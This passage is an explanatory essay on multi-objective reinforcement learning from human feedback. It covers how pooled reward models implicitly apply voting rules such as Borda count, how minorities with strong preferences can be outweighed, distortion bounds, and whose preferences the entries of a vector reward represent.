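# Whose preferences count in multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback

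## What is a vector reward, and how does it enter training from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and scores each answer. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. Ordinarily the score is a single number, even when people disagree. Multi-objective RLHF instead gives each answer a list of numbers, called a vector reward. Each number measures one objective, such as honesty or how satisfied a group of people is. A list can't be maximised the way a single number can, so somebody has to choose a rule that turns the list into a decision. When the entries represent people, that rule determines how much each person's preferences count.

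RLHF was first used on control problems and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) groups it with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF's particular role is to train style and preferences that are hard to write as a formula.

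### The ordinary pipeline

The standard method for training from human feedback dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on roughly 10,000 examples of requests with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. Then they collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts at this stage. Reinforcement learning comes last, and InstructGPT used another 31,000 prompts for it.

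Choices between answers are not yet scores. To get from one to the other, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends on the difference in their rewards. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂,

Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The function r is the reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers train it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)) over all comparisons.

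The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, which complicates comparing one group's scores with another's. The formula also has no term for who is choosing. If 70 of 100 annotators pick the first answer, the fitted gap is about 0.85, and it would be the same if every annotator were unsure and had a 70% chance of picking that answer. Lambert writes that preference modelling, at best, "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function".

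For the last stage it helps to have the word policy, which means the rule by which a model chooses its answers: a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy π towards whatever scored well. The quantity it maximises is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the average reward minus a penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Here it compares the current policy with π_ref, the policy at the start of this stage. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that chases its score without restraint can end up repeating itself, switching languages or producing nonsense. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the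 usual implementation, in which the penalty goes into the reward itself: the developer subtracts β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) from the score.

In theory, this problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If two answers were equally likely under π_ref and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer gets 73% of their combined probability when β = 1, 88% when β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% when β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a modest lead in reward into near certainty, so it matters a lot what the reward measures.

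### A reward with several entries

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is older than its use on language models. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses a reservoir as one of its recurring examples. The reservoir's operators want hydroelectric power, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding, but these goals conflict. Engineers commonly combine them into one number, with a large penalty for floods and some credit for power, then run the training, look at the result and adjust the number until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineers see only a few of the possible trade-offs, and that this practice puts "decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers".

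Their alternative starts from a multi-objective Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards, and a reward function **r**. All of this is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning except for **r**, which returns d numbers where the ordinary function returns one. Over a run the rewards add up entry by entry into a vector return, and the value of a policy is the average of that return:

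**V**(π) = E[**r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + γ²**r**₂ + …].

For language models most of this machinery drops away. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and in the standard set-up the run ends there, so there is only one term in the sum and nothing to discount. The value of a policy is then its average reward vector over prompts and answers,

**V**(π) = (E[r₁(x, y)], …, E[r_d(x, y)]).

Each of the functions r₁ to r_d can be a separate reward model. A developer might fit it to one group's comparisons, or to comparisons of answers on one quality.

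The case for treating alignment this way goes back to Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They reviewed the ethical, legal and safety frameworks that others had proposed for constraining AI systems and found that all require a decision-maker to weigh several factors that may conflict. They argued that maximising the expected value of a single utility supports such decisions poorly, and proposed keeping a vector of utilities and choosing actions by a non-linear rule. Some of the same researchers later extended the argument to disagreement between people. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe systems with one objective per value and systems with one per stakeholder, meaning anyone the model's decisions affect, whether or not they use it.

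### Three policies and no winner

Suppose a developer has trained three candidate policies, P, Q and R, for a user base of three groups. Each cell of the table gives a group's average reward under a policy. For now, we assume that a given reward means the same thing for every group, which is a large assumption.

| Policy | Group A (60% of users) | Group B (30%) | Group C (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
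| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every entry and strictly better on at least one. None of P, Q and R dominates another. P beats Q for groups A and B but loses for C, and the same holds between P and R, and between Q and R. A fourth policy with rewards (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) could easily be discarded because Q dominates it, being better for A and B and no worse for C.

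A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, meaning that any alternative that does better on one entry does worse on another. The set of such policies is the Pareto front, and all three candidates here are on it. Pareto-optimality is a weak test. P passes although group C gets almost nothing, and R passes although nine users in ten would be better off under either of the other two policies.

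A single reward ranks all policies, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so "the best policy" has a meaning before anyone says what they care about. Vector rewards give only a partial ordering, in which dominance ranks some pairs of policies and leaves the rest unranked. More data about P, Q and R would not help, since the developer already knows exactly how each group fares. Ranking them requires a judgment about how much of A's satisfaction is worth giving up for C's, which the vectors don't contain.

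### Supplying the rule

A scalarisation is any rule that turns a vector into a single number, which restores a complete ranking. If the inputs are the welfare levels of people or groups, the rule is a social welfare function. The simplest one adds up the entries, which gives 1.8 for P, 1.7 for Q and 1.5 for R, so P ranks first.

That sum already involves ethical judgments. It counts each group once, regardless of size, and when the developer moves from Q to P, it treats the gains of 0.2 each for A and B as together outweighing C's loss of 0.3. People would be divided over that trade, and other welfare functions, including those that give priority to the worst-off group, can rank the policies differently.

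In language-model training the usual scalarisation is a weighted sum. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, write the objective as

w₁E[r₁(x, y)] + … + w_dE[r_d(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Equal weights rank policies just as the plain sum does, apart from the KL penalty, which enters once and belongs to no objective. The formula looks as if it offers precise control, but the weights apply to rewards, and what a user cares about is behaviour. Kim and colleagues give the example of someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and finds that the resulting policy is not what they had in mind. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about power stations: doubling the reward for output need not double the output.

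*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a forum essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, argues for the multi-objective approach. A reader commenting on the essay raised the fair question of whether the approach differs from ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated reward. If a system computes a vector V and then applies a rule S, the reader wrote, it is simply maximising S(V).

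This seems right for weighted sums, since a developer can add up the weighted entries for each answer, use the total as the reward in the ordinary pipeline and get the same policy. With other rules, it matters whether the developer applies the rule before or after averaging. Suppose a policy gives two groups rewards of (1, 0) on half of all prompts and (0, 1) on the other half, and the rule takes the smaller entry. Applying the rule to each answer gives 0 every time, while applying it to the average vector, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.5. Hayes and colleagues call the first criterion expected scalarised returns and the second scalarised expected returns, and advise choosing between them by whether people care about single outcomes or the average over many. If the developer applies a rule other than a weighted sum to the averages, there is generally no per-answer score that the ordinary pipeline could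 use to get the same result.

The reader who raised the objection also granted that people can inspect the vector and change the rule while the system is running. Both advantages seem to matter more here than the technical point about optimisation. A developer who reports only that P scored 1.8 hides the 0.1 for group C, so people in that group can't see the trade-off and object to it.

### One policy now, or several to choose from later

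A developer needs to train only one policy if the rule for combining the rewards is known beforehand and unlikely to change. The developer uses the rule to turn the vector reward into a single number, then trains on that number to get the best policy under the rule, or as close to it as the training method gets.

If the rule is unknown, contested or likely to change, the developer can train a set of policies, each best under some plausible rule, and leave the choice among them for later. In the reservoir case, Hayes and colleagues suggest that a local council or government could review the policies and pick one, without anyone writing down a formula for what the public wants. Vamplew and colleagues consider making the choice through a consultation or vote among stakeholders, but warn that this would be slow and would have the known defects of voting systems.

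Training many language models is expensive, so the set has to be small. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* uses the fact that a policy trained for one set of weights is often nearly as good for neighbouring weights, so a limited number of policies can cover every possible weighting to within a chosen tolerance. The number of objectives is a separate difficulty. Vamplew and colleagues noted in 2024 that most work in the field dealt with only two to four, which is very few if every stakeholder is to have an entry in the reward vector.

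Someone still has to choose a policy from the set. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) observe in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that a Pareto front comes with no guidance on how to weigh its trade-offs, and that in practice it is often too large to compute. If a developer lets a committee choose among P, Q and R, the choice of committee matters a good deal.

Anyone who trains a model on a vector reward must therefore make four decisions that the mathematics does not settle. The first is what the entries represent, since users could be divided into groups other than A, B and C, or the entries could represent values instead. The second is who supplies the feedback behind each entry, the third is how to compare and combine the entries, and the fourth is who makes the other three decisions.

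## What does one pooled reward do to groups that disagree?

A developer who trains on a single reward makes the same four decisions, usually without noticing. Fitting one reward function to everybody's comparisons settles every disagreement among them, so it applies a rule for combining preferences even though nobody chose that rule.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 70% of people mildly prefer answer a to answer b, with a reward gap of +1, and the other 30% strongly prefer b, with a gap of −4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, someone in the majority picks a 73.1% of the time, and someone in the minority picks it 1.8% of the time. The pooled share of choices for a is

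0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517.

A reward model fitted to these choices scores option a above option b by log(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07. But the average gap across people, a minus b, is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. The reward model therefore ranks a first, although b is better on average.

Reinforcement learning enlarges even a small lead of 0.07. If the starting policy is equally likely to give either answer and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy gives answer *a* two-thirds of the time under the fitted reward, but less than 1% of the time under the average reward.

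The trouble arises because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Someone who already picks b 98% of the time can hardly pick it more often, however strongly they feel. If the minority's gap were −40, the pooled share for a would fall only to 51.2% and the fitted lead would still be about +0.05, even though the average gap would be −11.3.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example of the same form and a more general result. When the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, pooled fitting recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so the people who are surest of what they want count least. For someone who picks a with probability p, that variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.197 for a member of the majority here and 0.018 for a member of the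 minority.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users are slightly better off, but students who needed the grant may not find out how they could afford college. The reward model can't account for the difference between the two groups because income is hidden context, the paper's term for something that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model.

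All of this measures the strength of a person's preference by how consistently they choose. Someone with a gap of −4 might care a great deal or might just be less erratic than other people, and the comparisons alone don't distinguish the two.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

With only two answers, the pooled reward favours the one that gets more than half of the choices. With more answers, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that pooled fitting ranks them by normalised Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. An answer's score is the probability that a random person prefers it to another answer drawn at random from those sampled for the same prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved this result for RLHF in 2023, and a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*,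 traces the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to any answer's reward improves the fit. For each answer y, that condition works out as

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of Pr(y preferred to z),

where z runs over the sampled answers. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The argument assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

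*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of how Borda can depart from majority opinion. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Borda gives a colour one point each time a person ranks another colour below it, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first.

Borda can also rank answers differently from the average reward. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of people who read summaries. The first group gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second reverses the rewards for long and short, and the third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones (1.33 against 1), but medium ones win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, so the pooled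 reward ranks them first. Halpern and colleagues describe the general tendency as favouring answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some people strongly support, which can give bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. Some developers might want this from a model that serves everyone, and that aim is defensible, but they should know that they have adopted it.

A Borda count also depends on which answers the developer happened to sample, which is harder to defend. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups disagree about two answers. Raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even though nobody has changed their mind and the third answer is the worst of the three on average. The problem remains even with infinitely many comparisons. When Shirali and colleagues modelled the preferences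 behind a survey of 5,101 Americans about electric vehicles, a moderate change in the sampling also changed the top-ranked answer.

Developers can change the voting rule when they clean their data. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several judgments of each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. Fitting a reward to those choices gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in a majority vote.

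### Rewards that can't fit every ranking

Real reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they compute the score from features of the text and can't give each answer any score at all. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model. They asked whether such rewards meet two requirements from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions:

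- Pareto optimality, applied here to a ranking of answers: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce it, the fitted reward does produce it.

Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad class of similar loss functions fail both requirements on some sets of preferences. Borda meets the first requirement, so the failure to meet it must come from the restricted reward model.

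A reward model fitted to people's comparisons can reverse a preference they all share. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute this to a limit on how steep the reward can be overall. The limit arises because, where people disagree, a large reward gap in either direction contradicts many of them. Within that limit, the best fit prioritizes comparisons that are common or that involve very different answers. A unanimous preference between two similar answers has little effect on the fit and can end up reversed. This can still happen with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width from two upwards. Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality for linear rewards, under further assumptions, when the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the feature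 space, but majority consistency can fail even then.

The Pareto failure is probably less alarming in practice than it sounds, because thousands of labellers rarely agree unanimously and the proofs place the misranked answers very close together. Hollender and Kraiczy think the requirement matters more when a few written principles take the place of human voters, since a model could then rank a less helpful and more toxic answer higher. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF does satisfy majority consistency if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

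Both failures are avoidable under Ge and colleagues' assumptions. Their rule ranks answers from the top down, favouring those that win many majority contests, as long as a linear reward can produce the ranking and the ranking overrides no unanimous preference. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead penalise a linear reward for each such preference it gets wrong. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, this reduced violations of the two requirements by 16% compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting.

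### A labeller drawn at random

Rankings of answers do not directly show how well the finished model serves each person. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) address this for a model that chooses between two answers, picking each with the probability its fitted reward implies. They prove that everyone's expected welfare is the same as it would be under a lottery that, for each query, randomly draws one of the people who labelled it and gives the answer that person picks.

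The reason is closely related to the proof of the Borda result. At the best fit, the model's choices match the labellers' choices on average, when each query is weighted by the difference between its two answers' features. If a person's utility is linear in those features, the model's choices therefore give that person the same average welfare as the labellers' choices. In the 70/30 example, the model gives answer a 51.7% of the time, as a randomly drawn labeller would. Compared with tossing a coin, each member of the majority gains 0.017 and each member of the minority loses 0.069.

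The result holds only if utilities are linear and the mix of queries is the same in training and in use. The model matches the lottery only on average across queries, so it may differ on any particular one. A developer who trains with a weak KL penalty gets a more extreme policy, like the one above that gives answer *a* two-thirds of the time, and the lottery no longer describes it.

When labellers choose without error and each has the same chance of labelling every query, the lottery is what economists call a random dictatorship. It gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences, but Wojtowicz and colleagues show that there is no limit to how much average welfare it can lose. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely about something on which nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in real choices about kidney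 allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. They found that it was generally absent and that the losses were limited. Some of the 2,387 people who had judged language-model answers still fared worse than they would have under random choice. Some also did under the policy that maximised average welfare, so pooling was not the only cause.

Whoever recruits the labellers sets the weights in the lottery. A group that supplies 5% of the labels for a query has a 5% chance of deciding it, whatever its share of the users or of the people affected.

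### How much average welfare can a method lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a training method achieves with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2 means some population gets only half the average utility it could have had.

In their model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities, and is not the weight on the KL penalty. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

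Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which does without a reward model. Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to have its answers preferred to the other's, and looks for a policy that no rival beats on average. Its distortion is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee anything better.

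| Method | Distortion when the policy can move freely | Distortion when the policy must stay near π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | For large β, at least about β and at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the developer samples the two answers in a pair jointly |
| Nash learning | The factor above | The factor above |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | The factor above | The factor above |

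RLHF does so badly in the last column because the comparisons in the data don't match the choices open to the policy. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer c, which the policy can't give often without straying too far from π_ref. The fitted rewards for answers a and b then depend mainly on how each fares against c. Those results can be a poor guide to choosing between a and b, which is effectively the only choice the policy has.

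These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may be much easier to serve. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees and measured distortion within groups of drinkers. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 when the policy could give different groups different answers. Distortion is also based on an average, so a policy with a distortion of 1 may still give a small group almost nothing.

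### Why single comparisons hide intensity

Suppose β = 5 and a fifth of users value answer a at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining users value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first group nearly always picks a. The others pick it about 38% of the time, because they care so little that their choices are close to random. Overall, a wins 50.1% of its comparisons, and comparisons between any two other answers split evenly. Yet a's average utility is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 of every other answer.

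Gölz and colleagues prove their lower bound with a population like this one, balancing the groups so that every pair of answers splits exactly 50–50. The data then look like coin tosses, and relabelling the answers would not change them. No method can find the good answer except by luck, because a few people with strong preferences produce the same data as many people with weak ones.

More informative data would help. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows that two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, while one is not. However, its model assumes that everyone's preference vector has the same length, which is part of what we would like to measure. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that recording how long people take to choose can reveal the average preference, even when the labellers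 are anonymous. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for a better answer. Models trained with these judgments did better on later benchmarks than models trained on choices alone.

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues is a less demanding fix that works with ordinary comparisons. Standard fitting matches the share of people who chose each answer. The sign estimator instead chooses rewards whose rankings agree with as many of the choices as possible, regardless of how large that share is. It recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that strong feelings on one side balance strong feelings on the other.

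To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues had a language model stand in for 200 survey respondents and judge 43,834 pairs of answers. The estimator reduced the error, measured as the angle between the estimated preference vector and the true average, from 63° to 41°. Disagreement with the average preference about which answer was better fell from 12% to 8%. These results are encouraging because the simulated respondents did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, but the judgments came from a model rather than from people.

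The sign estimator does not fix the 70/30 example. It would rank a first, because 51.7% of the choices favour a. Only one side in that example has strong preferences, so the symmetry assumption fails badly. It seems likely to fail in the Pell Grant case too, because the students who need the information care far more than those who would rather skip it.

### What does the MaxMin-RLHF theorem prove?

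An early and influential argument against pooled rewards came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, who described their theorem as an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. They first bound the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward and those of the reward that fits a group u:

mismatch ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D).

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, D limits the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities, which for a single pair of answers is the difference in how often the two groups pick the first answer. In the 70/30 example, ε is 0.731 − 0.018 = 0.713 for both groups. Multiplying by 1 − η gives 0.21 for the majority and 0.50 for the minority, so the guaranteed mismatch is more than twice as large for the minority.

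The theorem extends this to policies. A group's alignment gap is the score of the policy that is best for that group minus the score of the pooled policy, where both scores are the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. The gap is at least a positive constant times ε(1 − η), so this lower bound rises with the group's distinctiveness and falls with its share of the feedback. The constant depends on the features, the model and the penalty weight.

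The impossibility theorem doesn't show that using several rewards would remove the gap. Its benchmark is each group's own best policy, and opposed groups have different best policies. In the 70/30 example without the KL penalty, if a policy gives answer a with probability p, the majority falls short of its best outcome by 1 − p and the minority by 4p. No value of p makes both shortfalls zero, however the developer arrived at the policy. Someone who knew both groups' rewards exactly and wanted to minimize the larger shortfall would choose p = 0.2, which leaves each group 0.8 short.

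Chakraborty and colleagues' demonstration is in one way more damaging to pooled rewards than their theorem, because it shows a loss that a better single policy could have avoided. They constructed a majority that cared about positive film reviews and hardly at all about length, and a minority that cared about short reviews and hardly at all about tone. A short, positive review would please both groups, but the model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews without keeping them short. In the 70/30 example, by contrast, no single policy can avoid the loss. The theorem does not distinguish between these two cases.

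They propose learning a separate reward for each group and training the policy for whichever group is worst off. With separate rewards, a developer can at least see that one group has a gap of +1 and the other −4, and can look for a policy that suits both. If no such policy exists and everybody must get the same one, the developer still has to choose p.

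## What should each entry of the vector stand for?

Chakraborty and colleagues give each group its own reward, but this is only one way to define the vector's entries. Vamplew and colleagues describe three designs, in which the entries stand for people, values, or values that each person weighs differently.

### People, values or both

If the vector has one entry per stakeholder, each entry measures how satisfied that person or group is with an answer overall. The developer asks people which answers they prefer and does not need a theory that explains their preferences. The three-policy example uses this design, with one entry each for groups A, B and C.

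If the vector has one entry per value, each entry measures a quality of the answer. Vamplew and colleagues mention one system with separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, and another that trades off 19 objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety. No entry stands for an individual person, so if users disagree about how much honesty matters compared with safety, whoever sets the weights decides for all of them.

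The two-layer design keeps values as the entries and adds a utility function for each stakeholder. Let **v** = (v₁, …, v_d) be a policy's scores on d values, and let uᵢ(**v**) be how good those scores are according to stakeholder i. A second function then combines the n utilities. Vamplew and colleagues use a generalised Gini function, which sorts the utilities from lowest to highest before weighting them:

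W(**v**) = w₁u₍₁₎(**v**) + w₂u₍₂₎(**v**) + … + w_n u₍n₎(**v**), with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_n.

Here u₍₁₎ is the utility of the worst-off person, u₍₂₎ that of the next worst-off, and so on, so people who are worse off count for more.

Suppose answer X scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for caution, while Y scores 0.5 and 0.8. Person 1 gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and caution a weight of 0.2, while person 2 gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Person 1's utility for X is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and the other utilities are calculated the same way.

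| Answer | Helpfulness | Caution | Utility for person 1 | Utility for person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The utilities sum to 1.35 for X and 1.27 for Y, so maximizing the sum favors X. Max-min, which uses only the worse-off person's utility, favors Y because that utility is 0.56 under Y and 0.55 under X. With the Gini function and weights that add up to 1, X wins unless the worse-off person's weight is above 0.9.

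A developer might average the two people's weights first, which gives 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.45 for caution. X then scores 0.675 and Y scores 0.635. These scores are half the sums above, so the ranking is the same. But they don't show that person 2 prefers Y, and max-min can no longer be used because it needs each person's score to find who is worse off.

Applying max-min to the values themselves is a different rule, which protects neglected values and only incidentally protects people. It also picks Y here, since Y's lowest score is 0.5 and X's is 0.4. But it would still pick Y if both people had person 1's weights, even though both would then prefer X.

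In 2024 Vamplew and colleagues knew of no existing system with both layers. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, have since worked one out for RLHF. In their version, the reward of group g is

r⁽ᵍ⁾(x, y) = (α₁⁽ᵍ⁾ r₁(x, y)ᵖ + … + α_m⁽ᵍ⁾ r_m(x, y)ᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1,

where r₁ to r_m are reward models for the objectives, which all groups share, and the α's are the group's own weights. The exponent p can also differ between groups. At p = 1 the formula is a weighted average, and lower values of p give more emphasis to whichever objective scores worst. To estimate the weights, Xiong and Singh propose showing a group two answers and asking on which objective they differ most. A group that keeps naming harmlessness probably gives it a large weight. The objectives in their experiments are harmlessness, helpfulness and humour.

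With the two-layer design, a developer can add a new person using only that person's weights, without training another reward model. The PRISM dataset already contains most of the data this design needs, since its participants rated answers on attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity and also reported how much each attribute mattered to them.

However, everyone must accept the same scores. Xiong and Singh call an objective's reward "the inherent value" and the weights "the subjective part" of each group. But people also disagree about what the objectives mean. Two people might both give caution a weight of 0.7 and still disagree about whether a frank answer on drug doses is cautious. No choice of weights can represent that disagreement, but a reward fitted to each person's overall preferences can.

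### What happens to whoever is not on the list?

Vamplew and colleagues require the objectives to cover every aspect of the problem that any stakeholder considers relevant. This is very demanding, but without it the vector can omit differences that stakeholders care about. If no entry measures privacy, for example, two answers that differ only in how much they reveal about a third party get identical vectors, and any weighting or welfare function gives them the same score.

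A missing group has the same problem. If the developer leaves out group C, the three policies have rewards P = (0.9, 0.8), Q = (0.7, 0.6) and R = (0.5, 0.5). P now dominates the other two, so both the sum and max-min pick it. With C included, max-min would have picked R. A rule that gives absolute priority to the worst-off can't help people whose rewards are not in the vector. They may still do well if they happen to want what the listed groups want.

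Stakeholders who never use the model are easy to leave out. If a landlord uses a chatbot to write to tenants, for example, the tenants give no feedback on the letters. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) notes that small children and non-human animals may need others to represent them. Future people would need representatives too. These groups can each have an entry if someone represents them, but the entry records what the representative thinks they want.

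Voting theory offers little help in deciding who belongs on the list, because a voting rule starts from a given set of voters. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), social choice seems unable to settle deeper questions about "standing, measurement, and aggregation". A developer who draws up the list is deciding standing, meaning whose interests count at all.

### Do group labels track disagreement?

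The easiest entries to obtain are categories that a survey already contains. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys and treats each country as one user group. That makes sense as a test bed, but a country is a poor stand-in for a preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that people within each of the five countries it covers differ significantly in which responses they prefer.

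How well demographics explain the way people label data depends on the task. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about US elections, and the links between demographics and labels were generally small. The strongest was between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. But on toxicity and hate speech, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that annotators' ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of polarisation, even where the data contained few annotators from the groups concerned. Consistent with both findings, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that demographics do not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, while psychological and moral traits do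 correlate with how people label.

Ethnicity and gender seem reasonable candidates for entries in a reward for non-toxic language, and much weaker ones in a reward for tone or length. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest using demographic labels to define and audit a population, without assuming that each group has a single view. In their example, one of two equally large groups chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a model reverses these figures. The audit is worthwhile because it would show that the model is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group, even though it matches the overall population at 50%.

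People also belong to several groups at once. Five attributes with four categories each make 1,024 combinations, so a study with 2,000 participants would average about two people per combination. Using the 20 categories as separate entries avoids such small groups, but the entries then overlap. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the weighted average usually used to combine groups into a population works only if every person is in exactly one group. If a developer lists women, rural residents and Catholics as entries, a rural Catholic woman is counted three times and an urban Protestant man is not counted at all.

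### Counting a group twice

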